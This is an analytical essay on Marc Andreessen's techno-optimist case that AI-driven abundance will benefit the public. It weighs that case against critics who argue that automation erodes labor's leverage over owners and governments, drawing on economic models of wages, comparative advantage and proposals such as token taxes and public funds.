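# Can markets and abundance protect the public once labor loses its leverage? The techno-optimist view and its critics

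## What the Techno-Optimist Manifesto claims

Techno-optimism is the view that technology and free markets are the main source of human welfare, and that societies should speed both up. Its best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has put billions of dollars into AI companies. He argues that ordinary people will share in the gains from AI without anyone having to arrange it, because competition lowers prices for every buyer. His critics answer that the public shared in past gains partly because owners and rulers needed its work, and that AI could end that need.

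Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) addressed five common fears about AI, including that it would take all the jobs and that its owners would end up with all the wealth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he extended the argument to technology as a whole, much of it in short lines that begin with "We believe".

The manifesto also argues for accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land to describe a loop between markets and invention. Cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spare, their spending creates new demand, and entrepreneurs meet that demand with new products, which make other goods cheaper. He wants people to keep this loop going deliberately, and he insists that the machine "works for us". The online AI branch of accelerationism calls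 itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with two e/acc accounts, the leading account @BasedBeffJezos and then @bayeslord. Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Land and the fictional character John Galt appear further down.

### The economic argument, step by step

Andreessen starts from productivity, the amount a society can make from given inputs. When new machines let firms make more from less, competition forces them to charge less, and Andreessen counts every fall in price as a raise for the people who buy the product. This is true in real terms, because real income is money income divided by the price level. If prices halve, a household that earns $50,000 can buy what $100,000 bought before, provided it keeps earning the $50,000. By abundance, Andreessen means continuing this process until physical goods cost as little as pencils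 and as many prices as possible are effectively zero.

Sellers might keep the savings for themselves. Against this Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98% is what economists call social surplus, value that goes to everyone else and mostly to buyers. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. (Nordhaus measured past innovations, and AI need not repeat the figure.)

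In the June essay, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology has a motive to share it, because he earns more by selling it to as many people as possible than by keeping it to himself. The largest possible market is all 8 billion people on the planet. His example is Elon Musk's published 2006 plan for the carmaker Tesla, which was to build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and use that money to build an even more affordable one. Musk became the richest man in the world this way, and would have been poorer had he sold only to the rich. Andreessen saw the same thing happening in AI in 2023, when Microsoft and Google were giving their chatbots away. He grants that inequality is a real problem but blames housing, education and health care, where in his view government intervention keeps new technology out. The whole argument concerns people as customers,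 so it applies only to those who have something to spend.

Most people get their income from work, and Andreessen uses an old point in economics to argue that machines won't leave them without it. The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work machines do is lost to people. Andreessen replies that when goods get cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Because human wants are endless, he argues, the new work never runs out. He also claims that wages rise, because employers pay according to what one more worker adds to output. Better tools increase that amount, and a rival will hire away anyone whose employer pays too little.

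In the manifesto, Andreessen also invokes comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even a party worse at everything gains from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose an AI system can make ten designs or ten meals in an hour, and a person can make one design or five meals. The system is better at both, but it gives up a whole design for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. The system's owner does best to keep it on designs and buy meals from the person, at any price between a fifth of a design and a whole one. Andreessen holds that in a properly free market this principle guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The example doesn't show whether the person could live on what the meals earn.

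Andreessen argues that competition makes sellers serve buyers. A seller who fails to please buyers must learn to do so or leave the market, whereas a monopoly or cartel can ignore them. He describes the motto of monopolies and cartels as "We don't care, because we don't have to." He believes that markets themselves prevent monopolies. He worries instead about regulatory capture, in which established firms get the government to write rules that shut out their rivals.

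### If machines take all existing work

Andreessen expects his readers to object that AI differs from the mechanical loom because it could replace all human labor. In the June essay he accepts this premise for the sake of argument and argues that productivity would then grow at an unprecedented rate. The prices of existing goods would fall to almost nothing, consumers would have far more to spend, and entrepreneurs would start new industries and hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the demand. If AI took over that new work too, he argues, the cycle would repeat and raise welfare, jobs and wages further, toward a material utopia that he says we would be lucky to reach.

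This answer conflates two situations. In the first, machines take every job that exists today, but people remain the cheaper or better choice for some of the work that comes next. The past has gone roughly like that, and Andreessen's cycle could well continue in such a world. Full automation is a harder case, because machines can then do all economically useful work more cheaply than people, including the new work, and an entrepreneur with a new product has little reason to hire anyone at a wage worth having. Consumers' spending power can "skyrocket" in that world only if they still have an income, and Andreessen does not say where it would come from.

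### Politics, welfare and concentrated power

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that it has adherents on the left and on the right. Commentators immediately disputed that it isn't political, as in Meyer's (2023) *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, published by Tech Policy Press, grants that the creed is not partisan but argues that it is political because it makes demands on policy. The manifesto supports this reading, since Andreessen names statism, central planning and the precautionary principle as enemies and describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, as a form of murder.

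Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He thinks people are meant to be useful and proud. But he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, since markets create the wealth that pays for it. These positions are compatible if nearly everyone has a job and only a few need help. Under full automation, most people would be vulnerable, and a welfare system large enough to support them would look much like the basic income he rejects.

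Andreessen says less about who would decide on such a system. He praises liberal democracies and wants them to be technologically strong, so he seems to assume they will keep working. He comes closer to this question when he concedes as "undoubtedly true" the complaint that technology removes choice from people's lives as machines make decisions for them. He replies that material abundance gives people more than enough freedom in return. This reply addresses people's freedom to choose how they live, but not their power to change what a government or a company does.

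Andreessen does worry that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. In the June essay, he borrows an economists' story about American Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers grew rich on the ban. He argues that the Baptists in AI are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. He cites the 2010 banking reform as a precedent. Congress meant it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

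He therefore argues that large AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no government-protected cartel. Startups should be free to compete, and the government should neither protect nor obstruct them. Open-source AI, which anyone may download and run, should face no regulatory barriers, so that the technology reaches people however little money they have. He also wants governments and companies to use AI together to defend against crime and other threats, and wants the United States and its allies to beat China to dominance in AI. A year later, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named bad government policy as the number one threat to startups. These measures would make it harder for one company to control AI, but they would do less for workers if many companies competed and none needed to employ them.

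### The view in 2025 and 2026

On 25 January 2025 Andreessen posted a remark that drew more anger than anything in the manifesto. He wrote that a world in which AI makes human wages crash is "logically, necessarily" one in which productivity soars and prices fall to near zero, a "consumer cornucopia" with "everything you need and want for pennies". He was describing what else would be true if wages crashed, and repeating the June essay's answer to people who predict such a crash. The wording does not support Landymore's reading, in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*, that Andreessen wants wages to crash.

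Even as a conditional, the claim is incomplete, because the post gives no reason to expect prices to fall further than pay. If wages fall by 90% and prices by 95%, a worker's real wage doubles, but if wages fall by 95% and prices by 90%, it halves. Someone with no income gains nothing even if goods sell for pennies.

In May 2026, David George, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, restated the jobs argument at length in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026). He relies mainly on history. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, and the workers who left it found jobs in factories, offices and hospitals. Travel agencies have about half the staff they had around 2000, but pay for those who stayed has risen from 87% to 99% of average weekly earnings. He concedes that AI will eliminate some roles, and that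 several groups of researchers have found entry-level jobs in highly exposed occupations harder to get. He also addresses the worry that a few people will become fantastically wealthy and leave the rest behind, arguing that the wealthy will have to spend their money somewhere and that their spending will create whole new service industries. That would help the rest only if the wealthy keep preferring services from people to services from machines.

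George also cites current data, which supported his view as of May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, listed several of the studies behind the essay. In one, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The main exception was a Stanford finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms since late 2022. Lichtenberg also noted that the firm's investments give it a stake in the conclusion, though that does not make the conclusion wrong.

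These figures describe firms' experience with the AI systems of the previous few years, so they are of little use for predicting employment in an economy where much stronger systems are in wide use. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that Lichtenberg summarizes, optimists like George and people who are alarmed differ mostly in their predictions about how fast AI will improve, how well firms will adopt it, and whether new jobs will appear soon enough to absorb the people it displaces.

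Andreessen returned to the subject in a sarcastic June 2026 post about a future with only one AI and a basic income.

Other wealthy optimists expect even more abundance than he does but disagree with him about politics. Musk predicted in July 2026 that money would stop mattering by 2036. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Musk reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, and that robots and AI will make more of both than anyone can consume. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and OpenAI investor, replied that he would add a condition: "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

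Khosla shares most of Andreessen's view of the technology. He told Fortune (2026) in March that from about 2030 AI could do 80% of all jobs, and that most of the $15 trillion of American output that now goes to labor would disappear. He guessed that by 2040 an income of $30,000 or even $10,000 would buy much more than $100,000 buys today. Prices would have to fall by more than 70% for this to be true of $30,000, and by more than 90% for $10,000.

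Khosla does not share the confidence that markets alone will deliver the result. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), he wrote that his vision is possible only with "a UBI-like mechanism", which Andreessen compares to a zoo. He also doubts that demand can always grow enough to preserve an occupation's income. If AI cut the cost of medical care by 90%, Americans would have to consume ten times as much of it to keep total spending on physicians' pay the same, and people will not break more bones because orthopedic care is cheap. George accepts that demand for some goods, such as smartphones or a household's third car, has a ceiling, but finds it absurd to think that demand for thinking has one. They can both be right, since Khosla is talking about single trades and George about the whole economy. Neither point establishes that people, rather than machines, will do the extra thinking.

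### Labor leverage

Khosla's condition raises the question of what would make politics permit abundance. Part of the historical answer is labor leverage, the power people have over owners and rulers because they can withhold the work, taxes and service that owners and rulers need. Workers use it when they strike, and citizens use it when they refuse to pay a tax or to enlist. It works without anyone's goodwill, but only while people are needed. If machines could do the work, staff the offices and fight the wars, threatening to withhold work or service would have little effect. The economist Anton Korinek told the New York Times in February 2026, in remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

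In such an economy, how well people live is separate from how much say they have. They could have cheap food and excellent medicine but no means of objecting when the owners of the machines changed the terms, or they could keep the vote and be poor. Andreessen's argument, which runs from productivity to prices to new jobs, is almost entirely about living standards. In Khosla's account, living standards depend on the public's say. He writes that capitalism operates "by the permission of democracy", and he expects voters to keep the power to grant or refuse that permission because he thinks that many competing AIs make a concentration of power unlikely.

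## The critics' case that the public also needs leverage

Khosla expects voters to keep their power over the economy after AI takes over most of the work. Other writers doubt this because they think the public has leverage only while governments and firms need people, and AI could meet those needs instead. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a firm that mistreats skilled staff loses them to a rival. If AI can supply the revenue, force and skills, governments and owners lose these reasons to treat people well. They may still do so out of conscience or habit, but the public can no longer make them.

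Suppose food, housing and medicine cost almost nothing, and every household receives a payment large enough to buy them. If the payer later halves the payment or attaches conditions to it, the household has nothing to withhold. Andreessen would probably answer that customers can go to a competitor. But a customer's threat to leave matters only as much as the money she spends, and most people's money comes from work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that about 60% of GDP goes to labor. People therefore steer production largely with money they have earned, whereas the household in the example would depend on money the payer could cut off.

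### Direct replies to the manifesto

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, responded to Andreessen's manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of the optimism and thinks that even a decade of delay in technology is very harmful. But he doesn't believe that the pursuit of profit alone will reliably lead to good technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research. Buterin credits these successes to deliberate, coordinated action rather than an inexorable "techno-capital machine".

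Buterin's main political fear is that a ruler may need very few people. Rulers of large empires had to work through local agents, who diluted their orders. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools could let 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. Robot armies would also remove the soldiers who can refuse an order. He believes people in a position to refuse have prevented nuclear wars and saved lives during the Holocaust. This danger doesn't depend on mass unemployment, since a ruler who automated only the police and the army would have less to fear from the public even if people still had jobs.

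Other critics who answered Andreessen by name include Meyer, Dave Karpf and Ezra Klein. But the most developed versions of the leverage argument are not replies to him, and one came out more than a year before the manifesto.

### Bargaining power at work

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes two uses of AI. Automation replaces a worker, while augmentation lets her do things she couldn't do before, as a bulldozer does for someone who had only a shovel. Both raise productivity. But augmented workers remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help make, while workers a machine can replace lose bargaining power, first with their employers and then in politics.

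Brynjolfsson attributes the difference to who controls knowledge. No one person can know everything a company needs to know, so the knowledge is spread among many people, a point for which he cites Friedrich Hayek, one of Andreessen's "patron saints." An employer cannot remove that knowledge from a worker's head or legally own it. According to the economic theory of incomplete contracts, whoever controls an indispensable asset gains both income and a voice in decisions. Once a machine holds the same knowledge, the machine's owner can copy, sell and accumulate that knowledge, and power once spread among many employees can become concentrated among a few people.

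He accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but he objects that the recipients would be too weak to prevent a later change that left them with little or nothing. He calls this situation, in which people without power have no way to improve their position, the Turing Trap. He cites free trade as a warning. Economists had proposed opening markets and then compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and reneged.

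Brynjolfsson wants to change incentives that he thinks favor automation too much, rather than slow the technology. In 2021 the top American federal tax rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. A firm that makes $1 billion in profit with a thousand employees also generates payroll and income taxes that a firm with the same profit and no employees does not. He would tax the two business models equally, or even favor wages.

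Augmentation would preserve leverage only while people still add something to what machines do. Brynjolfsson relied on a 2018 study in which he and two colleagues analyzed 950 occupations and found none that machine learning could do completely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that such gaps offer little lasting protection, because developers train each new model to fix the last one's weaknesses and most disappear quickly, often within a few months. If he is right, augmentation would mainly delay the loss of leverage.

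### The incentive to invest in people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power. The first reason explains why states build schools and why technology companies have done their engineers' laundry. An organization that got its revenue from AI would earn no return on either. Drago and Laine compare such an organization to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil does, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries.

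Drago and Laine's argument also applies to George's hope that the wealthy will spend their money on services from other people. They accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher. But that preference doesn't give parents the money for a school, and a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to fund one.

They suggest that the curse is taking hold if government budgets come to rely on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia's relies on oil, which supplies about 75% of its revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, though, and its citizens have done very well. A high share from AI companies would show that a government's incentives had changed, but not that it had acted on them.

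Full automation removes the first of the two reasons but does not obviously remove the second. In a democracy, people can still vote out a government that closes the schools, and Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their bleakest predictions therefore fit autocracies best. To extend them to democracies, one has to show that votes also lose their power when the public's work is no longer needed.

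### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. They suspect that the implicit influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

They trace the loss of this influence through three things that citizens provide:

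- **Tax revenue.** A state that taxes work has a reason to keep people productive. It loses this reason as AI profits replace wages as the source of its revenue.
- **The security apparatus.** A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which its police and soldiers come, and individual officers can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons weaken both limits, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it exerts any pressure.
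- **The legal system.** People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use their own judgment in doing so. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law could become so complex that citizens would struggle to use it against the state.

This could happen even if elections continued. Citizens could still vote for politicians who relied on AI systems to work out what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. But the government would have less to lose than before by taking those citizens' rights away.

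The economic, political and cultural losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits and persuading the public to accept the change, much as the tobacco industry influenced policy and attitudes for decades. Weaker rules then allow more replacement and more profit, while people who object have less income to organize with. People may also come to get much of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, and whoever shapes those systems could influence what voters want and make it harder for them to act together.

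Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between these systems as indifferent to human values, so the links could also work in the public's favor. Voters who still had power could use it to protect their incomes, which would in turn help them protect their vote. The outcome is uncertain. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, describes a similar danger, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

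### Concentrated wealth

Amodei expects great benefits from AI and thinks it could make the economy grow by 10–20% a year. He also fears that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy, while everyone else lost the economic leverage to resist. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the mass of the people, and that without that leverage, democracy's implicit social contract "may stop working". He credits others with developing this concern, which he shares.

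Amodei cites John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or roughly $600 billion in today's economy. Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026, and Amodei can imagine AI producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. He worries that the political effects have begun. AI data centers account for a substantial part of American growth, and technology companies have been reluctant to criticize the government. This is stronger evidence that wealth and government are drawing closer together than that the public has lost its economic leverage, since the economy still needs most people's work.

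### What could take labor's place

Some proposals would replace the lost revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, recommend studying a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI models take in and produce. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $1,000 for tokens would pay the government $100. Companies that supply the computing power would check the token count. The money would go to the country where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would collect revenue too.

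Governments may need such a tax because work could stop yielding much revenue. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable amount of work responds to taxation. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labor receives 60% of income and about 9% when labor receives 10%.

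A token tax could pay for public services, but it would give citizens nothing to withhold. It would also exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, so it would fall on final buyers. If those buyers had lost their wages, the state would have to give them money before it could tax what they spent.

Other proposals would give people income or assets. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei suggests a basic income, which could be funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative. Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and must distribute a set percentage to citizens. A stake in a company is more secure than an annual benefit, but the state would hold the fund's shares, so citizens would depend on the rule requiring it to pay them.

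Another proposal would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's compute, the computing power that AI runs on. Only that citizen could activate her portion or lease it to others. This comes closest to labor leverage, because people could refuse to lease. One person's refusal would hardly matter, so people would have to act together, as strikers do. The keys would also have to control enough compute that companies and the government couldn't manage without it.

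Drago and Laine would also try to prolong the value of human work by building AI tools that need a person's direction. Later, each person could have AI agents that reflect her judgment and knowledge and earn income for her. The state would tax her instead of the agents, so it would still depend on its citizens' incomes. The plan works only if a person's judgment and knowledge make her agents worth more than generic ones.

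Buterin's remedy is to speed up technologies, such as better vaccines, secure devices and encryption, that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy, among other things. These technologies would make people harder to coerce, though they wouldn't provide an income.

### The objection that people would depend on the state

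Andreessen's complaint that a basic income would turn people into farmed zoo animals applies to most of these schemes. A government strong enough to tax the richest companies in history and distribute the money would have great power over the people who lived on that money.

The critics largely concede this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributes AI wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. Redistribution then solves an economic problem by making people depend on a state that may be growing less responsive to them. Their image of people living like cattle on an industrial farm is close to Andreessen's. Drago and Laine oppose plans to put advanced AI under a single national authority. They recall that Soviet theory promised the concentration of power in the state would be temporary, but Stalin used that power for himself.

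The critics disagree with Andreessen about where the dependence comes from. If people without assets lose their wages to AI, they will depend on somebody whether or not the government acts. Without a public scheme, they would depend on the charity of owners, whom they cannot vote out. Andreessen can avoid this reply only if people keep their jobs.

The critics therefore focus on making the dependence less dangerous. Drago and Laine want stronger rules on campaign finance and corruption, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that help citizens track what their government does. They also want technical defenses against AI disasters, because a disaster would give governments a reason to centralize control.

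Techno-optimists also worry that higher taxes would slow innovation. Amodei replies that this is a reasonable concern in normal times, but not when the economy is growing by 10–20% a year and single individuals hold appreciable fractions of GDP. His reply doesn't resolve Drago and Laine's concern that a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that did not.

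All of these proposals depend on timing, because people need leverage to obtain a substitute for it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". His warning depends on the public still being able to force a tax on the rich, so it should be most persuasive while the economy still needs the public's work.

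## Do market gains reach people whose work is not needed?

Andreessen's 2% figure comes from William Nordhaus's 2004 study *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus reasoned that a firm that finds a cheaper way to make something keeps part of the saving as extra profit until rivals catch up, so he compared productivity growth with firms' profits beyond a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year while the saving continues. In total, they capture about 2.2% of the saving's value.

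Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the gains from their innovations is good evidence that competition takes most of the gains away from them, but it doesn't measure how everyone else divides the other 98%. The innovators' share would be the same whether the rest went to a million households or to ten. In the period Nordhaus studied, the gains spread widely partly because most households had wages to spend. His estimate also describes markets in which rivals could catch up, and an AI company with a lasting lead would keep more.

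### Falling wages and falling prices

Suppose a household earns and spends 1,000 a month. Its wages then fall by 60%, to 400, and all prices fall by 90%, so the goods it used to buy now cost 100. Its real income has quadrupled. Andreessen is right that people can gain from AI while their pay falls.

Now suppose housing takes 30% of the household's spending and gets no cheaper. The old basket costs 370, of which 300 is housing, and real income rises by only 8%. The household can do somewhat better by buying more of what has become cheap, but a 10% rent increase would leave it able to afford only the old basket. With no wage, capital or transfer, it could buy nothing in either case.

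Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives a reason to take the housing case seriously. Machines can make more machines but not more land, and competition for land, energy and raw materials will increase in a fast-growing economy. He thinks computers, robots and human labor may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. Taller buildings and new energy sources could ease the shortage, but he expects even abundant goods to keep a price above zero because resources used for one thing will still be unavailable for another.

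### What comparative advantage guarantees

Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade, but not how much each gains, so it doesn't support Andreessen's guarantee of high employment. Korinek points out that horses have always had a comparative advantage over people at something, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

The earlier example of designs and meals shows how this could happen to a person. The AI system makes ten meals in an hour and the person makes five. Suppose anyone can rent another such system for $10 an hour. Half an hour of its time produces five meals, so nobody will pay the person more than $5 for an hour's cooking. In general:

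highest wage = a × p

Here *a* is the computing needed to do an hour of the person's work, and *p* is the price of a machine-hour. In the example, *a* is half a machine-hour and *p* is $10. If that price falls to $1, the highest wage falls to 50 cents. The person's comparative advantage in cooking hasn't changed, since she still gives up only a fifth of a design for each meal. She can also still find buyers at 10 cents a meal. Whether she can live on 50 cents an hour depends mostly on the prices of things machines haven't made cheaper.

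### Wages under full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives the same limit from a model of the whole economy. He assumes that computing can do all valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. The economy can keep growing without an expansion of supplementary work.

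Restrepo explains why people and machines wouldn't divide the bottleneck work between them the way trading countries divide production. If they did, the work done by machines would keep expanding while the work done by people stayed the same size, and the shortage of human work would hold back growth. It is therefore profitable to use machines for every kind of bottleneck work. After that, a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing she saves, because that is all she contributes. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but they earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

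Wages then stop growing with the economy, and the labor share falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^28 for everyone alive, and uses a long-run estimate of 10^54 for computers.

Workers could still earn decent pay if labor's share of income fell to nearly zero. In Restrepo's model, total wages are at least as high as they were before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would not accept less. This argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land and energy, the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just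 as we own labor." But a tenant who owns no land could lose wages while her landlord gained.

Even in the favorable version of the model, workers lose their leverage. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that nobody would miss us in the economy he describes.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine how wages might change on the way to AGI, meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a collection of small tasks that differ in complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which happens faster.

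| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

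In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse even though output growth eventually reaches 18% a year, compared with about 2% in the business-as-usual scenario. With their starting values, full automation cuts the wage by almost two-thirds from its initial level, regardless of how much people save.

Wages also depend on other assumptions. If AI also speeds up innovation, wages can rise again. If society reserves enough jobs for people, as it might with judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But wages do worse if production needs a resource in fixed supply. In a version of the model where owners of such a resource receive 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.

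These results look more pessimistic than Restrepo's largely because the starting points differ. He compares full automation with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 61% of tasks and raising the value of the people who do the rest. Workers could therefore end up better off than if computers had never existed, but much worse off than they are now.

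### Scarce computing

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes the best-known argument that people could keep well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. His reasons are that computing will always be limited and that people don't need it to work.

In his example, a gigaflop of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times as good.

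This is consistent with the wage formula. Matching an hour of the human doctor's work takes a fifth of a gigaflop, which is worth $400 when used for engineering, so she can charge the $200 her work is worth. If companies built so much computing that a gigaflop was worth only $500, a fifth of one would cost $100, and she could charge no more than that. Smith doesn't expect this to happen, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI, which will keep its price high. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing, measured in goods, instead settles at a constant level. Wages also level off and don't share in later growth.

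Some evidence supports Smith's view of demand. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But the wage limit also depends on how much computing a job takes, which is falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the doctor's $400 limit would fall to about $133 after one year and $44 after two, even if the price of computing stayed the same. The estimate comes from test questions rather than medical appointments, and the improvement must eventually slow, but wages could fall a long way first.

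Smith says good jobs are possible, not guaranteed. He worries most about competition for energy, which both people and AI need. AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. He cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he said readers could treat it as an argument for some legal limit on data centers. Andreessen invokes the same economic principle as Smith but wants AI companies to build as fast as they can.

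### Do owners need mass customers?

Another reply to the critics is that business owners need the public to have money, because otherwise they would have nobody to sell to. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this with a model in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries. Each good has a single owner, who needs skilled staff to mass-produce it. When AI replaces the staff, the middle class disappears and everyone is left with the same income from unskilled work.

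Suppose each worker earns 100, and each good sells for 10 and costs 2 to make. Workers can buy ten goods. If the revenue from a 50% tax on profits were shared equally, they could buy between 16 and 17. The owner who makes the fifteenth good on workers' shopping lists wants the tax because he has no mass market without it. But the owner who makes the fifth good already sells to everyone, and the tax would cut his profit on each sale from 8 to 4.

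The outcome depends on who sets policy. If a luxury maker did, he would usually choose AI together with a basic income just large enough for people to buy his product. If the state couldn't collect enough tax to fund that income, he would rather block AI. But when owners compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities can outbid the luxury makers, and they push redistribution down to zero.

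So some owners need prosperous customers, but those owners don't necessarily win. The model is less useful for predicting how poor people would become, because Saint-Paul assumes that each owner holds his price at the old level and keeps all the savings from AI. Nordhaus found nearly the opposite. With strong competition, prices in the example would fall toward 2, and the same wage would buy almost fifty goods. The workers in the example also still earn a wage. If they lost it, even the makers of necessities would lose their mass market, though owners could keep producing for one another.

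### Prices, competition and access in late 2026

The price of AI has fallen much as Andreessen predicted. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with the price of the cheapest class of models halving about every 1.1 years.

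The best models, however, have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A buyer who must match the strongest competitor may therefore pay more, even though last year's level of ability has become much cheaper.

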